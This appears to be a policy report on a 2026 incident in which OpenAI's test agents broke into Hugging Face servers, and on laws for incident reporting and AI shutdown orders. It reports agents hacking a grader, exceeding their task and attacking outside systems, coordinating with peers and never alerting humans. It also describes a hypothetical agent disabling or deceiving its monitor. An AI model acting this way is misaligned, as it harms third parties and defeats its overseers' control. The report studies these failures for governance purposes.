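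OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30. An AI model sorted the agents and the researchers had no time to check its work closely, so the exact split is unreliable, but on both accounts the agents wanted a better score.

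Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). Still, many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One explained why it would continue anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join because it considered the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. No agent alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found at most six that considered it.

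Nothing in these records suggests that the agents wanted to survive or to escape from OpenAI. Some even agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results could help other agents. A developer that tests only for self-preservation would have missed this danger. The incident does fit one part of the classic argument about loss of control, that capable agents will gather access and resources because these help with almost any goal. Two thirds of the 100 agents showed interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, whatever their other goals.

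Agents also meet impossible tasks in ordinary work, so removing them from ExploitGym would remove only the immediate cause. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried to break into the internal server to reach them. Any office that gives an agent a dead link or an expired password creates much the same situation.

### Incidents at other organisations

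Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%).

A rate of 8% is much too high for systems that run in large numbers. If each run carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in 20 runs is

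1 − (112 ÷ 122)^20 ≈ 82%

OpenAI's agents influenced one another, which made the break-in worse. After one of them found a way into Hugging Face, it told the others, and over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined in.

### Who answers for it

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Schneier, a security expert, asks why OpenAI faces no charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He adds that the break-in would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

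Schneier compares the break-in to the Morris worm, a program that a student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. It spread through the early internet far faster than he had planned. A jury convicted Morris under the same Act, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, not that he meant to damage them.

The comparison helps OpenAI more than Schneier suggests. Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. The agents cannot stand trial, so there may be no one to convict under a hacking law that requires intent. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests two days after learning that agents had taken over an internal server is evidence of carelessness rather than intent, and carelessness is usually a matter for civil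 law.

Civil courts and regulators may therefore settle the question first. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Australia has opened an inquiry. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

The outside researchers could not demand documents, as a court or regulator can. OpenAI chose the dates they examined, could remove any non-public information from their report, and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They could not run the research model. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge knowing, as they drafted, that a harsh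 report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily granting some of this, since a company with more to hide could have refused.

### A warning or a product of the test

In its report, OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation, and predicts that criminals will soon use such groups on purpose. On 19 July, a different internal model in a separate test found material that the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator rights. The earlier agents had finished days before, so ending their run had not undone what they had set up.

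A more reassuring reading is that OpenAI removed the safeguards from a hacking model and told it to hack, and the model did as it was told. OpenAI stresses in its summary that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the models with the instructions and software from its coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps.

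That reading is partly right. The reduced safeguards mattered a great deal, but the agents also disobeyed their instructions, which ruled out every method except the specified flaw. A drop to 1% would also have left about seven attackers instead of 700. Seven agents might never have organised themselves as the 700 did, but it took only one to find the first way in. Developers will keep running tests without safeguards because they cannot otherwise learn what a model can do, so the isolation around such tests has to hold even when the model behaves badly.

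The most cautious assessment of the wider risk is the October 2026 evidence review by Uuk and colleagues. It covers eight properties that an AI system might need for loss of control to occur, and evaluates the strength of the evidence for each.

| Property | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Acting independently towards goals | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | Weakly plausible |
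| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself to other computers | Speculative |
| Awareness of its own situation | Weakly implausible |

Three of the reviewers separately judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. They marked each point as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made a study speculative. If most marks were "doubtful", its finding was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on which way the evidence pointed. A finding could be rated highly plausible or highly implausible only if most marks were "reasonable".

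The reviewers chose the studies by hand, and striking results attract more attention, so the selection probably favors evidence that the risk exists. Where the reviewers still judged the evidence weak, that judgment is more convincing. On the other hand, the review covers none of the 2026 incidents, does not estimate how the properties would combine, and leaves out cases where people gradually hand over decisions to machines.

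The break-in had a real victim and involved behavior that no researcher had set up, both of which those studies lacked. It is strong evidence of reward hacking, but it provides little evidence about self-preservation and cannot show how often such incidents happen. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions. If so, much of the best evidence will come from accidents, and it will matter who is allowed to investigate them.

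Whether OpenAI lost control depends again on the definition. The incident fits the wording of the EU's Code of Practice, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents for days. It does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of those remaining noted that their credentials no longer worked. One concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

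## Laws that make developers plan for and report loss of control

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to write down how they will keep control of them and to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. Whether these laws cover a model depends mainly on how much computing power went into it, whereas the EU's oversight rule for high-risk AI depends on how someone uses a system. The American laws can therefore apply before anyone outside the company has used the model. None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before training or releasing a model.

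### Three states, one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first of these laws, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for an alternative, and SB 53 follows their report. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

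SB 53 lists loss of control as one of three ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

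SB 53's definition refers to control by the developer or the user, whereas most official definitions don't specify whose control they mean. It does not mention the state or the public, and the law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. SB 53 is therefore mostly about systems that nobody can stop, and it does little about unaccountable actors who control AI. Because the definition is limited to a "single incident", it also leaves out a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines.

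Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a plan that covers ten topics. These include how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if the model is, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. The tenth topic is the risk from models the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must follow the plan and review it every year.

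Legislators weakened the bill during its passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public reports. Anthropic supported the bill, and several industry groups opposed it or wanted further changes.

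New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments aligned the act with California's law. The final act dropped the ban, audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

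The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes further than California's law in a few places. The plan must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Large developers must give the state a list of their main owners and three named contacts, which could save hours in an emergency. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, can write further rules, for instance on what a developer must disclose after an incident.

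Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), a requirement that California had dropped. Its definitions are almost identical to those in the other two states' laws.

### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

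The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to analyse four risks for every covered model, including loss of control. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps risks "acceptable", in the wording reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. The American laws contain no such condition, but the Code lets developers write their own criteria for what is acceptable. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

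| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plan and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or running in New York | As in California | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 operations |
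| Loss of control | Model evades control of its developer or user | Same | Same | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Written plan | Published framework | Published framework, "in detail" | Published framework | Framework and model report for the Commission |
| Tests | Developer chooses them and publishes a summary at release | Same | Same | Required, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
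| Outside check | Plan describes use of third parties | Same | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

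The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum penalty is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

All three state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their penalty clauses apply only to large developers. If a start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing trains a frontier model, uses it internally and fails to report an incident, none of the three laws sets a fine.

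### When an internal model disables a monitor

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased frontier model to write code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the security team discovers that an agent running on this model has disabled the program that monitors it. The team stops the agent and restarts the monitor. Nobody is hurt and no data has left the company.

In all three states, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so this category does not apply. Another category, which might apply, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It can apply even if no one is hurt and the company has not released the model.

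Whether the developer must report therefore depends on how the agent got around the monitor. If the agent switched the monitor off because it was slowing down the work, and left a plain record of the command, it deceived nobody and the developer has nothing to report. If it sent the monitor false records so that the screen looked normal, the developer has to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. A company that wants to avoid a report can argue that an agent tidying up code would not have killed 50 people.

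The table assumes that the agent did deceive its developer and that the team realised this at once.

| Place | Who receives the report | Deadline | When no report is due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | No deception, a test meant to provoke it, or no material increase in catastrophic risk |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 March | As in California, or the model is not developed, deployed or running in New York |
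| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 9 a.m. on 4 March | As in California |
| EU | The Commission's AI Office | None | The event caused none of the harms that make an incident "serious" |

The AI Act generally applies to a model only once a provider places it on the EU market. The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Even if the developer also sold the model in Europe, an event would count as a serious incident only if it led to a harm such as a death, a disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. A signatory of the Code would still have to update its report on a marketed model if the event undermined its argument that the risks were acceptable.

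The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what the Code requires after a serious incident. The first report must explain the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The American reports require much less detail. Illinois, for example, asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement".

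OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which is worse than what the imagined agent did, but it is still unclear whether the break-in would count under California's law. Nobody was injured, and no known damage came near $1 billion. The agents did spend days trying to fool a grader that they believed was checking their work, but marking answers may not be "monitoring", and the grader's check was never switched on.

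Another weakness is that the deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York and Illinois, when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. OpenAI took eight days to connect the break-in with its own agents, so even under a 72-hour rule it would have had until the eleventh day to report. Poor monitoring therefore gives a developer more time, and a developer with no monitoring may never discover an incident that it would have to report.

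*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm, as incidents. By that definition, the disabled monitor is an incident whether or not the agent lied. But monitors also fail for ordinary reasons, so the definition could produce too many reports. A state office that received them all could fail to act on important ones, like the desk at Citigroup that did not escalate 284 alerts. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model disables or bypasses a safeguard without permission. This would exclude ordinary crashes and would not require proof of deception.

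### What else covers internal models

The company's own plan may be more important than the reporting duty. The plan must cover models that get around oversight, so it should state what the company will do when an agent disables a monitor. If the company promises in the plan that staff will suspend the model, but they keep it running, California can fine the company for breaking the plan even if the event was not a reportable incident.

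Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the state office must agree to any different schedule. A loss-of-control event might appear in the next summary, but only if it led the developer to carry out or revise an assessment.

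These summaries are confidential. The law requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model kept inside the company doesn't need one. If OpenAI's unreleased research model had stayed within its test, the law would not have required a public report on it.

An employee could report the matter. In California, staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety. If the company punishes them and they sue, they must show that their disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses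 it. But the protection covers only a small group of staff, and legislators removed contractors from it. An engineer on another team who notices the disabled monitor has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Holding developers to their own plans

All four regimes let the developer decide which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what to do if a model has them. The developer must then follow the plan it wrote. American meat plants have worked under a similar rule since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies where its meat could become contaminated and sets its own limits, and government inspectors check that it keeps to them.

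The best reason for this approach is that regulators know less than developers. Only OpenAI could have known that its agents were using a software server as a message board, and no legislator in 2025 would have thought to forbid it. Safety methods also change quickly. A law that required today's method of monitoring an agent's written reasoning could become useless if future models stop writing their reasoning down, and developers would still have to pay to comply.

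Leading developers had published such frameworks before any law required them to. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's preamble but found that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. When the plans are binding, rivals and researchers can compare them, an employee can point to a sentence that the company is ignoring, and an attorney general can sue over a broken promise even if no one has been hurt. European regulators also try to make it easier to report incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing.

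The main objection is that firms set their own thresholds. According to the California committee's analysis, the bill does not prescribe any particular standards. Suppose two developers each take eight days to stop agents that have disabled a monitor. One had promised in its plan to stop any such agent within an hour, and the other had promised an "appropriate response". California can fine the first developer, but the second can probably defend eight days as appropriate. This gives company lawyers a good reason to prefer vague plans.

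A developer can also lower its standards later. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's consent. Public embarrassment may not prevent this, since in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a well-known pledge to pause development.

New York requires detail and lets its office write rules, which could make vague plans harder to defend. The Commission can do more, because the Act itself requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a plan that clearly falls short of the state of the art does not meet that duty. How well this works depends on whether officials know enough to disagree with a developer about its own model.

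Like Knight Capital's compliance certificate, a good plan does not prove that a developer has control. SB 53 requires a plan for responding to incidents, but it sets no maximum time for stopping an agent and does not require anyone to rehearse the plan. Meat inspectors can test the meat as well as read the plant's plan, but none of the three state laws gives officials the right to test a model.

### The Illinois audit

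Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from transparency to verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

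The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. It does not have to judge whether the developer's danger thresholds are sensible, so a company with a vague plan could pass. The required assessment of internal controls is more promising. It includes whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the plan. An honest assessment would show whether anyone can halt a model, information that Carlucci and colleagues could not find in companies' public documents.

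The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as in financial auditing, and an auditor that hopes for next year's contract may be reluctant to write a harsh report. The developer may also insist that auditors read documents on its premises and take no notes. It publishes the report with redactions, and even the state's officials receive a redacted copy. Such an audit can catch a company that ignores its plan, but officials may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a serious failure.

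### Enforcement by December 2026

At the end of 2026, only California's law and the EU's rules are in force. California's developers have had to report critical safety incidents since January, but the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised and aggregated findings, starting in January 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many reports developers filed in the law's first year, or whether a company that should have filed one failed to do so. The law covers few companies because few are large enough, so the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

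Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. But the law leaves other duties and remedies in place, so a state that takes a developer to court, as California did with OpenAI in November 2026, can also use laws with larger penalties. SB 53 does not authorise any official to order a model switched off, a question that California's November 2026 proposals address.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also now impose fines. Providers' duties began a year earlier, but the Commission could not enforce them until then. A provider can be fined solely for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but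 the Commission can already ask about newer ones.

These powers are of limited use for a model that stays inside the company, because the Commission's authority depends on a model reaching the European market. California can fine a developer over an internal model but cannot inspect the model. The models that caused the trouble in July were internal, so the Commission has the weakest claim to regulate them even though it has the best tools.

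### Should federal law override the states?

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws, and many in Washington want to stop the states from filling the gap. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal state laws. This one told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress can replace them with a national rule.

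Supporters of a federal override argue that a model is the same in every state, and that a developer should not have to satisfy 50 legislatures. Levi and colleagues already describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. A federal agency could also use classified information and hire specialists a state emergency office could not afford. It would make little sense for Illinois to handle a threat to national security alone.

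So far the state laws differ little. The three states share their thresholds and most of their definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model taking shape. A developer that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor once a year can meet nearly all the requirements of all three. The argument against a patchwork of laws will become stronger if other states write laws that differ from these. California and Illinois already accept that argument for their own cities, which they bar from regulating frontier models.

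Supporters of the state laws reply that the alternative has been no law at all. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling. States can also try different rules. Illinois will soon find out whether a yearly audit works, and Congress could copy it or learn from its failure.

All three states already let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state recognises as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois recognises a federal standard only if it also requires comparable independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could matter a great deal for military models.

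These clauses provide a standard for judging any federal bill, including the FRONTIER Act. A bill that replaced the state laws with a federal duty to plan, report and submit to audits would lose little, and could add the testing powers that the states lack. If a bill instead cancelled the state laws and left developers to their own voluntary frameworks, a company whose model deceived its monitor would once again have no duty to tell any American regulator.

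## Giving governments the power to order a shutdown

The American state laws on frontier AI require developers to write plans and report incidents, but they do not let any official switch a model off. Two proposals from 2026 would create that power. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and a report by California's government recommends giving it to the state. Neither proposal was law in early December 2026.

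Under the bill, a developer would keep the means to stop its own models and would use them when Homeland Security told it to. Despite the bill's name, the department would have no direct access to the developer's servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

### Which companies the bill covers

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

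The revenue test could delay coverage of new models. California's SB 53 counts all of a developer's revenue, whereas the bill counts only revenue "from such technology". If that means one particular model, then a model launched in February 2027 has no revenue from 2026, and its developer would escape the bill until January 2028. Companies often replace their models within a year, so some models might never be covered. The bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the Secretary could close this gap, but a later Secretary could reopen it.

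### What they would have to be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, block particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Homeland Security would write the rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The department would have to consider a graduated approach to credible risks of an incident, but would not have to adopt it. A company might first slow the model, give it less computing power or disable one capability. If that was not enough, it could suspend the model or shut it down. It could also move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

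The bill sets no time limit for stopping a model, so a company that needs six hours still has the required ability. CISA would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting a model down, but they would be voluntary. The bill does not mention drills.

### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could give an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples of unintended goals include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

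Most of these incidents don't require any harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that a program looks finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal. If the bill covers unreleased models, the agent in the previous section that disabled its monitor would count whether or not it deceived anyone. Because the threshold is so low, the main limit on the Secretary is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

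The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need a judge's approval. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks the company's compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress. Because the weights are preserved, the company can restart the model if the order was a mistake.

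The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The order stays in force throughout, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department's review ends. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill does not specify when an order ends.

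### Paying the fine instead

A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day. Anthropic has stated an annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of over $47 billion, or about $129 million a day, so the larger fine is about 16% of its daily revenue. If the Secretary ordered Anthropic to shut down a model that earned more than that share, the fine would be smaller than the revenue it lost by obeying.

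Profit is the fairer comparison, since a model that is switched off no longer uses expensive computing power. Suppose Anthropic keeps 40% of its revenue after running costs (an invented figure). Stopping all its models would then cost it about $52 million a day, still more than twice the fine. The department could impose the fine only after notice and a hearing, so the fine would put little pressure on anyone in the first hours of an emergency.

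But the bill has a stronger sanction. The Secretary can refer a case to the attorney general, who can ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". Executives who ignored the court's order would risk contempt of court, which is harder to treat as a business expense.

### Where the bill stands

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, because otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it.

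Its chances should improve in the new Congress, where Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But President Trump has opposed measures that could slow the industry, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House, 31 more than 259. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that a kill switch is among the ideas under discussion, but that there is no clear consensus on which could become law.

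### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The drafters of Lieu and Moran's bill probably did not have the Hugging Face break-in in mind, which may be why the text fits that case so badly. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. However, Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) calls it a direct response to recent incidents of this kind.

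One difficulty is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the agents never left the test, because it started their runs as part of an evaluation and they broke into Hugging Face to get a better score on it. The bill does not define "other structured testing" or specify where it must take place. The exclusion is reasonable, though, because developers need to provoke bad behavior in tests without risking a shutdown order every time they succeed.

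The government could reply by citing the bill's definition of red-teaming, which is structured testing "in a controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, so "other structured testing" should also mean testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI did not control the agents' environment once they were on Hugging Face's servers, the attack there was real, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. If the exclusion applied anyway, a developer could avoid the law by describing everything its agents did as testing.

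The government's argument is stronger, but OpenAI's is good enough to take to court. Congress could settle the matter by adding that an event is no longer part of a test once the system acts on a computer without its owner's consent. The exclusion could still protect agents that took over their own developer's servers, as OpenAI's did.

The requirement to offer a system to others is another difficulty. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and only a few on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. The text is less clear, because this requirement appears in the definition of the company, not of the technology. OpenAI might therefore qualify through its public models and owe the same duties for every expensive model it runs. If each duty applies only to a model that the company sells, the Secretary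 could have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model used in most of the attack. If the revenue test also applies model by model, the bill would not have covered OpenAI at all, since GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026 and earned nothing in 2025.

Better drafting would not have stopped the attack. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but nobody knew whose they were until 20 July, so the government would not have known which company to order to shut them down. An order could have helped afterwards, because OpenAI overlooked a related version of the research model until 29 July, and a federal inspection might have found it sooner.

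### California's plan to act before an incident

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out in November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Its recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them.

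The recommendations would let the state act on a threat, whereas the federal bill requires an incident. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. If agents were misusing a payment tool, for example, the state might order the developer to disable the tool and leave the rest of the model running. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

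The state could step in only if the developer first failed to act, so it matters whether the developer's own shutdown procedure works. In the podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which strongly supports the plan, Wiblin says that each company would need a tested procedure and an independent evaluator to check it. The company would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting or copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders getting into the shutdown controls. Those controls would attract criminals, who could use them to threaten to cut off every business that relies on the model. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan adds that the procedures would cover stopping both training and agents, and that developers would work them out with their cloud providers.

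| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill in a House committee | Recommendations |
| When officials can give an order | After an incident | When catastrophe or loss of control threatens and the company is not acting |
| How far the order can go | Proportionate to the incident | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| When the order ends | Not specified | When the danger has passed |
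| Effect of a challenge | Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order | Order stays in force unless a court suspends it |
| Shutdown drills | None | Regular, with independent checks |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Independent verifiers | None | The state licenses them |
| AI systems that build AI | Not mentioned | Disclosure every quarter and a power to impose a cap |

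Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, which would close the largest gap in SB 53. The hypothetical team that found its monitor disabled at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 would have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to tell the state.

A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority, but it takes effect about three months after the session ends. Developers could then sue, and they might claim that the law violates free speech, regulates conduct outside California, or lets the state shut down a business without due process.

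### Licences for independent verifiers

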